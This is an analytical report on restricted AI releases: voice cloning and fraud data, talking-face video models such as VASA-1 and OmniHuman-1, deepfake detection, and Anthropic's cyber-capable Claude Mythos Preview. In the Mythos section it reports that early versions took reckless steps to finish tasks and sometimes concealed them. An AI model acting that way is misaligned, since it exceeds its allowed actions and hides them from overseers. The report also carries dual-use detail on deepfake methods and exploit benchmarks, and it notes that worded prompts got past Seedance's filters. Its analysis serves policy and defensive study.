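Experiments suggest that listeners often can't tell a cloned voice from a real one. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 people. Listeners who compared a clone with a genuine recording of the original speaker thought they were hearing the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was real or artificial, they recognised the artificial ones only about 60% of the time.

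*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* reached a similar result with cheap tools that need little audio. Under some conditions, listeners could not reliably tell clones from human recordings, and they tended to call the clones human. The researchers found "hyperrealism", in which artificial voices seem more human than real ones, for some individual voices but not overall.

Clones seemed less convincing as copies of a particular person in a larger study, *VIPBench* (Tang, 2026). It collected 124,876 judgements from 1,290 listeners, who heard pairs of recordings based on the voices of 100 public figures and decided whether each pair came from one person. When a clone was paired with a genuine recording of the same speaker, listeners accepted the match 59% of the time, compared with the 80% that Barrington and colleagues found. The two studies used different speakers and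 recordings, and may have used cloning software of different quality, so the gap doesn't show that clones have become worse.

None of these figures measures how often scams succeed. A mother knows her son's voice far better than a volunteer knows the voices in an experiment, which should make her harder to fool. But nobody has warned her that the voice may be fake, and she may be listening on a bad line while someone screams about a car crash. A fraudster can also make many calls and needs only a few to succeed.

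Teaching people to listen more carefully may not help them much in spotting cloned voices. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to artificial speech but did not make the listeners better at identifying it. The researchers hope longer, specialised training will work better. Until it does, public education of the kind OpenAI proposed should probably teach people to hang up and ring their relative back on a number they know.

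### What the fraud figures can show

The closest official figure for losses to voice cloning comes from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which counts Americans' complaints to the bureau about internet crime. In 2025, 22,364 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. These complaints also cover fake profiles, written messages and videos, and no official figure gives the losses from cloned voices alone.

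| Type of fraud, among complaints mentioning AI | Reported losses in 2025 | How criminals may use a cloned voice |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | A celebrity or executive recommends a scheme |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | A "manager" orders a payment |
| Romance and other abuse of trust | $19 million | A "relative" or lover asks for money |
| Employment | $13 million | A job applicant disguises their identity |

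The fraud most closely associated with voice cloning is the "distress" call, in which a supposed grandchild or other relative begs for money after an accident or arrest. The FBI put losses from these calls at just over $5 million, less than 1% of total AI-related losses. That figure may include losses from calls made without AI, since the scam is much older than voice cloning and an actor can also do it by muffling their voice.

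The FBI believes that the true losses to fraud involving AI are higher. Investment fraud as a whole cost victims more than $8 billion, and the bureau takes the gap between that figure and the $632 million as a sign that many victims do not realise AI was involved. Some surely don't, but the gap alone can't show how many, because much investment fraud may not involve AI.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, counts a broader group of scams in which criminals pose as somebody else. The FTC (2026) reported losses of $3.5 billion to these scams in 2025, up from about $1.2 billion in 2020. Much of the rise came too early for voice cloning to explain it, since reported losses had already reached about $2.6 billion in 2022, before ElevenLabs opened its service.

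All these totals depend on victims coming forward, and many are too ashamed to do so. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) contrasts the $15.9 billion that people reported losing to scams with estimates of more than $500 billion a year. Given this uncertainty, the $5 million for distress calls is weak evidence either that the problem is small or that cloned voices are behind much of the increase in fraud.

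### The Biden robocall and the rules on cloned voices

The best-known political misuse of voice cloning in the United States came two months before OpenAI announced Voice Engine. In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received automated calls in which a copy of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician to make the recording, and the magician used software from another company, ElevenLabs. Kramer said he had wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI.

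The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, fined Kramer $6 million that September for disguising the number the calls came from, which would have been an offence even if a human impressionist had voiced them. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him of all charges in June 2025.

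On 8 February 2024, while the case was still under investigation, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on telephone calls, so callers generally need the recipient's consent before using one in an automated call. The ruling settled the question for political campaigns and telemarketers, and gave state prosecutors a clearer basis for action. It does much less to deter fraudsters abroad, who are already breaking more serious laws.

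That August the FCC proposed requiring callers to disclose their use of AI-generated voices, but a year later it had not adopted the rule. The February ruling also became less secure in June 2025, when the Supreme Court decided, in a dispute over unwanted faxes, that federal trial courts need not follow the FCC's interpretation of the same 1991 law in lawsuits between private parties. A judge may still agree that a cloned voice is artificial, which seems the natural reading, but must now decide that independently.

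State law may have had more effect than the FCC's ruling on what companies offer, since it can apply to the companies that sell voice cloning and not just the people who make the calls. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, lets customers upload a voice sample and use the cloned voice immediately, but only in the United States and not in Illinois. xAI probably excluded Illinois because the state requires companies to get written consent before collecting a voiceprint and lets individuals sue those that don't.

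### Would cloning in ChatGPT have made a difference?

GZERO Media's *That robot sounds just like you* compared OpenAI's announcement to a "warning shot" and pointed out that even if OpenAI behaved responsibly, others might not. Criminals could indeed use ElevenLabs or a downloaded model throughout the period, and the Biden call shows that a person with a modest budget could clone a voice before most people had heard of Voice Engine. OpenAI's restraint probably prevented very little organised fraud.

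The case for restraint is stronger for people who would never look for a cloning service. BGR's writer worried about an ordinary person who clones a friend's voice for fun and makes it say something awful. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If a cloning button had tempted one in 10,000 of them to copy someone's voice without permission, 50,000 people would have done so. Many would only have played a joke, but some would have made fake confessions or sexual recordings of classmates. Nobody has measured how many people would have behaved this way, so the benefit of restraint is plausible but unproven.

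This argument assumes a button with no serious consent check. Under the check that OpenAI now uses for business customers, a prankster would need the friend to read the consent sentence aloud. A fraudster could submit a fake consent recording made with another company's voice clone, but would then already have a clone and gain little from a second one.

OpenAI therefore had a good reason to wait in 2024, if it had not yet built a reliable check. That reason is weaker now that the check exists. People about to have throat surgery still can't use ChatGPT to preserve their own voice, and may have to turn to a company that only asks them to tick a box.

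## Talking-face and human video models that were not released

A talking-face model turns a portrait photo and a sound recording into video of the person in the photo speaking, which a fraudster could use to impersonate them on a video call. Microsoft, Alibaba and ByteDance each showed such a model in 2024 or early 2025 without letting anyone download it, as Google had done earlier with its image generator Imagen. Only Microsoft gave the risk of misuse as its reason, and all three companies later put the technology into products.

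### How VASA-1 separates a face from its movement

Microsoft announced VASA-1 in April 2024. A portrait photo mixes what a person looks like with what the face was doing when the camera clicked, and a model that animates the photo has to change the second without disturbing the first. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *VASA-1*, describe a set of networks that convert a picture of a face into four groups of numbers:

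- the appearance of the head in three dimensions
- the person's identity
- the position of the head
- all movement within the face, including the lips, expression, gaze and blinking

Another network, the decoder, turns the four groups back into a picture.

People often tilt their heads as they smile, so networks trained only to rebuild pictures may store part of the smile with the head position. The team prevented this by swapping the numbers for head position and expression between pictures during training. For example, a woman might face left with a neutral expression in one frame of a video and face the camera with a smile in another. The software applies the first frame's head position to the second frame, and separately applies the second frame's smile to the first. Both results should show her facing left and smiling, so the training penalises any difference between them.

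In another exercise, the software applies one person's movements to someone else's face, and a face-recognition network checks that the face still resembles its owner. This exercise raised the average similarity score from 0.72 to 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match. The model can then apply a nod or a frown learned from one person to a stranger's photo.

### From a recording to live video

VASA-1 makes a video in four steps:

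1. It extracts the appearance and identity from the photo.
2. An existing speech network converts the recording into numbers that describe the sound at each moment.
3. A third network starts with random noise in place of the head positions and facial movements, and removes the noise in 50 steps, guided by the sound. A user can also set the direction of the gaze, the distance from the camera and the general mood.
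4. The decoder combines the movements with the face and draws the frames.

The model processes a long recording in short segments. It starts each segment from the last few frames of the previous one so that the head does not jump between them.

In the third step, the network predicts the movement both with the sound and without it, and the software exaggerates the difference. Leaving out the other controls, the usual setting is

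movement = 1.5 × prediction with sound − 0.5 × prediction without sound

If the network would open the mouth 6 millimetres with the sound and 4 without it, the mouth opens 7 millimetres in the finished video. The lips therefore follow the speech slightly more closely than real lips do.

VASA-1 is fast because its noise removal deals only with movement, which takes far fewer numbers to describe than a picture. On a desktop computer with one RTX 4090, a graphics card sold to gamers, it produced 512 × 512 pixel video at 45 frames a second from a finished recording. With live sound, it produced 40 frames a second after a 0.17-second delay, which is short enough for conversation.

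Xu and colleagues compared it with three older models on 32 one-minute clips, mostly of lessons and online coaching.

| | Lip-sync score (higher is better) | Match of head movement to sound (higher is better) | Distance from real video (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MakeItTalk | −0.12 | 0.002 | 304.8 |
| Audio2Head | 5.99 | 0.205 | 209.8 |
| SadTalker | 5.50 | 0.383 | 214.5 |
| VASA-1 | 7.96 | 0.465 | 105.9 |
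| Real video | 7.19 | 0.559 | 29.3 |

VASA-1 scored higher than real video on lip-sync because of the exaggeration; without it, the score was 7.13. The last column compares the overall statistics of generated and genuine clips. VASA-1's distance was half that of the best older model, but still much worse than real footage's. Software produced all these scores, and the team did not report asking viewers whether the videos looked real, which matters most for deception.

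### Microsoft's condition for a release

Microsoft said in a research post, which The Stack dates to 15 April 2024, that it had no plans to release a demo, API, product or further technical details until it was "certain that the technology will be used responsibly and in accordance with proper regulations". Biometric Update's *Microsoft teases easy video deepfake tool, declines to release it* reported that some observers compared this to inventing dynamite and remarking that somebody might blow things up with it.

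According to the paper, the team trained VASA-1 in about ten days on a workstation with four professional graphics cards, using roughly 500,000 short clips, many of them from a public collection. A version trained on a tenth of the clips matched the speech almost as well, though its heads moved less. As with VALL-E, a capable university group could have attempted a copy from these published details.

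VASA-1 reached the public 17 months later, on 29 September 2025, when Microsoft began testing animated faces for its Copilot chatbot. Tech Edition's *Microsoft gives Copilot AI human-like faces for real-time chats* cites a post on Copilot's Discord server saying that the feature ran on VASA-1. Microsoft's *Introducing a more immersive chat experience with Copilot Portraits* describes 40 faces, chosen by the company and designed to look drawn rather than photographed. Only adults in the United States, Britain and Canada could use them, with session and daily time limits. Users could not upload photos, which removed most of the danger of impersonation. In 2026 Microsoft began retiring Copilot Labs, the test site that hosted the feature.

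At its Ignite conference in November 2025, Microsoft opened a public preview of Photo Avatar, also based on VASA-1, which animates a single image for business customers. Customers can add faces of their own. According to Microsoft's *What is custom text to speech avatar*, they need only one photo, but they must apply for access and have the consent of any real person pictured. At first Microsoft's staff helped make each custom avatar, but a later update let customers make them in its online portal. By October 2026 customers also had to supply a video of the person consenting, according to Microsoft's *Turn enterprise knowledge into a personalized voice and avatar agent in minutes* (2026).

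It is doubtful that Microsoft has met its own condition. Read literally, the first half could never be met, because no company can be certain how its customers will behave. The second half depends on which regulations Microsoft considers proper. The European Union's duty to disclose deepfakes, for instance, was not due to take effect until August 2026, nine months after the preview opened. Instead of certainty, Microsoft relied on controls over whose face the model can animate. OpenAI took the same approach with Voice Engine, supplying the voices itself before it let approved customers add their own. This is a sensible way to release the technology, but a lower standard than the one Microsoft announced.

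### EMO and OmniHuman-1, withheld without a safety reason

Alibaba had shown a model called EMO in February 2024. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2024) built it from Stable Diffusion, the open image generator, and trained it on more than 250 hours of people talking and singing. Unlike VASA-1, EMO removes noise from compressed versions of the images and uses no separate description of the movement. A parallel copy of the network processes the photo to keep the face consistent, and the sound determines everything else.

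Twenty volunteers rated EMO's faces as more vivid than those of earlier models, at 4.38 out of 5 compared with 3.22 for the next best, DreamTalk. But EMO was too slow for live calls. It needed 18 seconds on an expensive data-centre processor to make 12 frames, so one minute of video at 30 frames a second would take about 45 minutes.

Alibaba opened a GitHub page for EMO but put no code there. In their paper, Tian and colleagues discussed EMO's speed and the stray hands that sometimes appeared in its videos, but not misuse. Some people assumed that Alibaba withheld the code because it feared deepfakes, but commercial reasons are at least as likely, because Alibaba put EMO into its Tongyi app that April, about two months after showing it. Users could animate a photo with songs and catchphrases that Alibaba supplied, but could not add their own recordings, a limit that happened to block most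 impersonation. Alibaba later sold EMO to developers through its cloud service.

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, showed OmniHuman-1 a year after EMO. The model animates the whole body, including hand gestures and people playing musical instruments, and accepts pictures of any shape. *OmniHuman-1* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to better use of training data. Earlier teams threw away most of their footage because the lips were hard to see or did not match the sound. ByteDance had 18,700 hours of video of people, and only 13% passed such checks. It used the rest, guided by written descriptions, to teach the model how bodies move in general, and the 13% to teach it how movement follows speech.

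The team varied the mixture and had 20 people compare the results. Nearly 70% preferred the model that used sound in half its training, while 18% preferred the one trained only on footage that had passed the checks.

The OmniHuman-1 paper gives no safety reason for keeping the model private, and its conclusion does not mention impersonation. News reports focused on deepfakes, but the idea that ByteDance held the model back for that reason is an inference. During 2025 ByteDance began offering OmniHuman in its video-making app Dreamina and through a paid API. For both Chinese models, "not released" mostly meant that the company kept the weights private while selling access to the model.

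### Models that anyone could download

SadTalker, one of the older models in Microsoft's test, had been free to download since 2023 and could make a photo talk, though rather stiffly. AniPortrait, from the Chinese company Tencent, followed in March 2024, a few weeks before VASA-1. Xu and colleagues called AniPortrait's results promising but slow to produce. People could therefore make crude recorded fakes with publicly available tools before VASA-1 appeared.

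Better open models soon followed. A team led by Fudan University in Shanghai released Hallo in June 2024, and Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group released EchoMimic in July. Lin and colleagues later tested both against OmniHuman-1, using clips of celebrities and clips of actors recorded indoors.

| Model | Date of paper | Lip-sync score, celebrities | Distance from real video, celebrities | Lip-sync score, actors | Distance from real video, actors |
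|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SadTalker | 2023 | 3.84 | 171.8 | 4.30 | 22.5 |
| Hallo | June 2024 | 4.13 | 54.0 | 4.06 | 38.5 |
| EchoMimic | July 2024 | 3.14 | 54.7 | 3.29 | 54.1 |
| Hallo3 | December 2024 | 3.93 | 42.1 | 4.45 | 26.0 |
| OmniHuman-1 | February 2025 | 5.20 | 46.4 | 5.26 | 15.9 |

OmniHuman-1 clearly led on lip-sync, but Hallo3, which anyone could download, came closer to real video overall on the celebrity clips. ByteDance ran these tests on its own model, and they cover only faces, where OmniHuman-1's advantage is probably smallest.

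Neither paper compares VASA-1 with the open models of 2024, but both report results for SadTalker. VASA-1's lip-sync score was 45% to 51% higher than SadTalker's. Hallo's score was 7% higher than SadTalker's on the celebrity clips and slightly lower on the actors' clips. The papers used different clips, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the first good open models were still well behind VASA-1 at matching lips to speech.

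They were also too slow for live use. In July 2024, the Chinese video company Kuaishou released LivePortrait, an open model that copies movements from a video of one person onto a photo of another. It can draw a frame in about 13 milliseconds on the same graphics card that Microsoft used, and it does not need sound. Someone impersonating another person on a live call can supply the movements with their own face, so LivePortrait was arguably more useful for this purpose than VASA-1. An open model suited to live impersonation was therefore available about three months after Microsoft announced VASA-1.

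Audio-driven copies of Microsoft's design took longer to appear. *JoyVASA* (November 2024) cites VASA-1 and, like it, generates facial and head movements from audio separately from the person's appearance. Its developers at the Chinese company JD Health released the weights and extended the method to animals. Ant Group followed in early 2025, around nine months after Microsoft's announcement, with Ditto, an open model that does the same in real time.

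By the middle of 2025, models that could generate whole-body video like OmniHuman-1's were available to download. Tencent released the weights of HunyuanVideo-Avatar that May. In August Alibaba released Wan2.2-S2V, which makes half-body or full-body video from a photo and a recording, and reported that it outperformed OmniHuman. Even if Alibaba's comparison was generous, the lag was only about four to six months. The Wan2.2-S2V release also supports the view that Alibaba withheld EMO for commercial reasons, since a company that had kept EMO's weights private out of fear of deepfakes would have had little reason to give away a more capable model 18 months later.

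### ByteDance limits real faces in Seedance 2.0

ByteDance did cite respect for real people when it withdrew part of a later model, Seedance 2.0. The model generates video and sound together from a written description or images, and can cut between several scenes. It entered open testing on Saturday 7 February 2026 in Jimeng, the Chinese version of Dreamina. Two days later Pan Tianhong, who runs the technology channel MediaStorm, posted a demonstration. Sixth Tone reports that, from a single photo of Pan, the model recreated his voice, his office and a view of him from behind. He had supplied no recording, according to TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026).

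A photo contains very little information about how somebody sounds, so the most likely explanation is that the training data included some of Pan's many online videos and the model learned to associate his face with his voice and surroundings. If so, people with few videos online would be much less likely to have their voices copied this way, though a stranger could still put their faces into any scene.

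Within a day, ByteDance stopped Seedance 2.0 users from uploading photos of real people. Trivium China, in *ByteDance stops uploads of human photos for seedance 2.0* (2026), noted that the company had not explained the change and interpreted it as a precaution. According to Villpress, ByteDance then said that "the boundary of creativity is respect" and that the model had attracted more attention than expected.

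The ban on real faces came before the Hollywood studios' letters and had a different cause. The studios accused ByteDance of copying their characters, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA objected to the use of its members' voices and faces. Industry groups called the copyright violations blatant (Ortutay, 2026, *Top Hollywood screenwriter warns TikTok's new tool is at the gates*). ByteDance promised stronger safeguards for intellectual property and likenesses, and in March it paused the worldwide launch. Caixin's *ByteDance Halts Global Rollout of Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Dispute* (2026) attributes that pause to copyright, so it should not count as a safety decision.

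ByteDance went ahead with the worldwide launch at the end of March, excluding the United States, and kept the limit on faces. The Decoder's *Bytedance rolls out Seedance 2.0 to 100 countries* reports that customers could not use realistic human faces as source material. Approved customers could choose from more than 10,000 invented people or obtain a real person's explicit permission. ByteDance also labelled the videos as AI-generated. The Next Web (2026) reported that carefully worded prompts could still get past the filters and produce characters that evoked a real person.

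The limit on faces protects private individuals most, because a user generally has to supply a picture to imitate them. A text prompt can be enough to imitate a film star, whose face appears thousands of times in the training data. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor quoted in Information Age's *China's Seedance AI video model freaks out Hollywood*, was more worried about personal and emotional harm to identifiable people than about the studios' commercial losses.

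### A HK$200 million fraud and the limits of detection

The best-documented fraud using fake face video happened before Microsoft, Alibaba or ByteDance showed any of these models. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer. The employee suspected a trick, but then joined a video call with fake versions of the officer and several colleagues, and made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$25 million).

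Hong Kong police said they believed the fraudsters in the Arup case had prepared the video in advance from public footage and added false voices. The fake colleagues gave instructions and hardly interacted with their victim. The fraud therefore needed neither real-time generation nor a model that works from a single photo, VASA-1's main advances. Older tools could be enough for such a fraud, though a live model would make the call more convincing and let the fraudster answer questions.

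It is much harder to say how common this is. As with cloned voices, the FBI's figures do not show losses from fake video separately, and a single spectacular case is poor evidence of how much the average company or family stands to lose.

People are not good at recognising such fakes. Psychologists led by Alexander Diel pooled the results of 56 studies and found that participants identified deepfake videos correctly about 57% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, which was within the margin of error. The studies date from 2024 or earlier, so they mostly tested cruder fakes than today's models produce. But people may do better when the fake shows someone they know, as in the voice experiments.

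Software detects fake videos well when it has been trained to recognize them. Microsoft's team trained a detector that told VASA-1's videos from real ones with 97.8% accuracy. Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms on a large video site. If one video in 1,000 were fake and the detector were equally accurate on both kinds, it would catch 98 of the 100 fakes among 100,000 videos and wrongly flag about 2,200 genuine ones.

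Detectors also become less accurate when fakes come from unfamiliar sources. In 2025 researchers connected with TrueMedia.org, a non-profit that checked political media, published Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of real and fake material that had circulated online. The open detectors they tested scored about 50% lower on its videos than on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better, though not as well as human forensic experts. Microsoft's team found that adding VASA-1's output to the training data helped general detectors recognise other fakes, but gave no figures. Deepfake-Eval-2024 contains nothing from newer models such as OmniHuman-1 or Seedance 2.0, so its scores may overstate how well the same detectors would do on videos now in circulation.

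## Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, limited to chosen organisations

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model it would not offer to the public because the model was so good at finding and attacking flaws in software. Unlike Microsoft with VALL-E, Anthropic gave access to outside organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had an equally capable tool.

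### Access for defenders

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that also handles research, office work and ordinary programming. Anthropic did not train it specifically for hacking. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) attribute its hacking skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made it better at repairing software flaws. A developer would therefore struggle to remove the hacking skill while keeping the repair skill.

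Anthropic named the access programme *Project Glasswing* (2026) and listed 12 launch partners, which were Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic pledged up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations. The credits are valued at Anthropic's own prices, so they probably cost it less than their stated value. Of the $4 million, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to two open-source security projects, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation.

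Anthropic said it eventually wanted customers to be able to use models of this class safely and at scale. It first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try these on a less capable model. Meanwhile, partners could use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity. Anthropic's software monitored their requests for misuse but did not block any, because blocking them would also have stopped legitimate security work.

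Anthropic limited the release voluntarily. Its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction, according to the company's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks. The main reason was the risk of people misusing the model, although Anthropic had also worried about what the model might do by itself. Before letting staff use an early version widely, on 24 February, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model would damage the company's systems. Early versions sometimes took reckless steps to finish a difficult task, and in rare cases seemed to conceal those steps.

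### Finding a flaw and using it

An attacker needs to find a vulnerability, which is a flaw that makes an attack possible, and build an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to crash a machine, steal data or take control. Anthropic tested the model's ability to do both and compared it with Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best model until then.

| Test | Task | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
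| CyberGym | Reproduce 1,507 known flaws in open-source software from a general description | 83% | 67% |
| Firefox 147 | Turn known crashes in the browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits | 181 exploits | 2 exploits in several hundred attempts |
| OSS-Fuzz projects | Cause the most serious crash possible from about 7,000 starting points | 10 cases of full control | None |

Mythos Preview also solved all 35 tasks that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a set of hacking-competition challenges, in all ten attempts at each. A test can't measure further improvement once a model gets a perfect score, so Anthropic relied more on tests on real software.

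The most striking result is the 181 Firefox exploits. They would not have provided 181 ways into somebody's computer, because Anthropic had left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that contains an attack, and Firefox's developers had already repaired the flaws in the next version. The *System Card* describes 250 attempts, which would make the success rate about 72%. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws. Without them, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. The score therefore mostly measures how reliably the model picked the most useful flaws and finished the exploit.

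In the OSS-Fuzz test, Anthropic graded crashes from 1 (basic) to 5 (complete control of the program). Opus 4.6 produced one crash at level 3 and none higher, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully updated programs.

Anthropic also had the model search real software for unknown flaws. It found thousands, including one that had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search that found this flaw took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000. Security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them.

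Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. This matters more for the decision to withhold the model than the OpenBSD discovery, because it suggests that people who could not write such an attack themselves could now get one from the model.

### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran its own trials of Mythos Preview. The model succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts.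 It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It could not finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment.

Real networks are often harder to attack than the simulated ones, which had no defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended systems once it had access to the network, but drew no conclusion about whether it could break into well-defended ones.

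A newer version did better in May, finishing The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to AISI figures quoted in Shah's (2026) *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. AISI had estimated in February that models' hacking abilities were doubling every 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both exceeded that pace, though it was unclear whether they had started a new trend or made a single jump.

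The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of them on building exploits, into one index. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on the older tests.

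Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding flaws. In April, the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 major organisations was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. But Anthropic had just given those looking for flaws up to $100 million in credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

### Could defenders stay ahead?

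The argument for Project Glasswing is that defenders can use a head start to make software safer before attackers have a comparable model. Before then, defenders have to find the flaws that attackers would later find, report them to the software's maintainers and have them repaired, and users have to install the repairs.

In its May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that its roughly 50 partners had together found more than ten thousand serious flaws (rated high or critical). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the table shows how far work on the serious flaws it found had progressed by 22 May.

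| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated serious by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers as serious | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

(Anthropic sent some of the 530 reports unchecked, at the maintainers' request, so they are not simply a subset of the 1,094.)

Reporting was already slow. People had checked fewer than a third of the flaws the model rated serious, and Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. It could not send them all at once because some of the volunteers who maintain open-source software had asked it to slow down to give them time to write fixes. Maintainers were already busy before Glasswing. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, quotes Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely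 used program curl, as saying he was spending hours a day on AI-assisted reports, many of them "really good".

Repairs were even slower, and maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic expected about 3,900 of the 6,202 to prove real and serious, and maintainers had patched about 2% of that number. These figures come from early in the process. Maintainers normally have 90 days to repair a flaw before the finder publishes it, and Anthropic may have missed some unannounced repairs. Anthropic said patches took two weeks on average, but if that average covers only finished repairs, it leaves out the hardest cases.

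Companies fixing their own code were much faster. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They did not have to persuade outside volunteers to act. The head start therefore probably helped large companies more than it helped the open-source projects they depend on.

Anthropic gave no figures for how many users had installed the repairs. This is a serious gap because publishing a repair shows attackers where the flaw was. When Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview public descriptions of known flaws and the code that fixed them, it built working exploits without help, one of them in under a day for less than $2,000. By October, attackers could do something similar with a model they had downloaded. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that, for six Firefox releases, GLM-5.3 turned repairs into working exploits before the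 updates had reached users, at about $1,000 each. People who are slow to install updates may therefore be at greater risk after a repair is published than when nobody knew about the flaw.

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards. Anthropic's disclosure rules allow up to 90 days for a repair and another 45 before Anthropic publishes the details, about four and a half months in all. One round of reports could fit into a six-month head start, but thousands of reports probably could not, because they are sent no faster than volunteers can handle them.

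Even a finished search for flaws does not make software permanently safe. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept making progress as it processed more text, up to the limit of the test. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, reports Drew Breunig's conclusion that defenders must spend more on looking for flaws than attackers do. This is harder for a small company with its own software than for a popular open-source program, whose users can share the cost of one search and all benefit from the repair.

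Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to win in the long run, after a difficult transition. They compare language models to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Fuzzers became a standard defensive tool, despite early worries that they would mainly help attackers. Glasswing was meant for the transition period. Judging by the May figures, it gave a useful start to companies that could repair their own software quickly, but had not yet done much for the rest.

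### Publicity, access and small models

Some sceptics saw the announcement as advertising. Willison conceded that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz" but thought the caution was justified here. He traced the OpenBSD fix himself and found that the surrounding code was about 27 years old. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi argued that a false claim would soon have backfired, because the world's biggest technology and security firms were using the model. Those firms were also receiving free credits, so AISI's tests are better evidence for the claim, though they don't show whether Anthropic also wanted publicity.

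Another complaint was that the head start went mainly to large firms. Anthropic's scan of open-source projects and its donations partly addressed this, since everyone who uses those projects benefits. In June Anthropic also added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including providers of water, power and healthcare. It estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by the damage an attack would do is defensible, but it leaves out any hospital or small software firm whose failure would hurt only thousands. When about 200 organisations had access, Anthropic itself wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools.

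Limited access also meant that fewer people could check Anthropic's claims. On the day of the announcement, over 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched, so Anthropic could not responsibly describe them. For some, it published a hash, a short code computed from a document describing the flaw. Once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had the document in April. Until then, outsiders cannot use the hash to check whether the flaw is real. AISI, Epoch AI and the evaluation group METR all tested the model, which is more outside scrutiny than Voicebox or VASA-1 received. But Anthropic decided who got access, so independent researchers it had not invited could not repeat the tests.

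The most damaging objection was that cheaper public models could find the same flaws. AISLE, a security start-up, claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, so this does not show that the small models equal Mythos Preview. The test on curl is stronger evidence for the objection. Curl's maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Carlini and colleagues also acknowledged that Opus 4.6, which was on general sale, had found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked.

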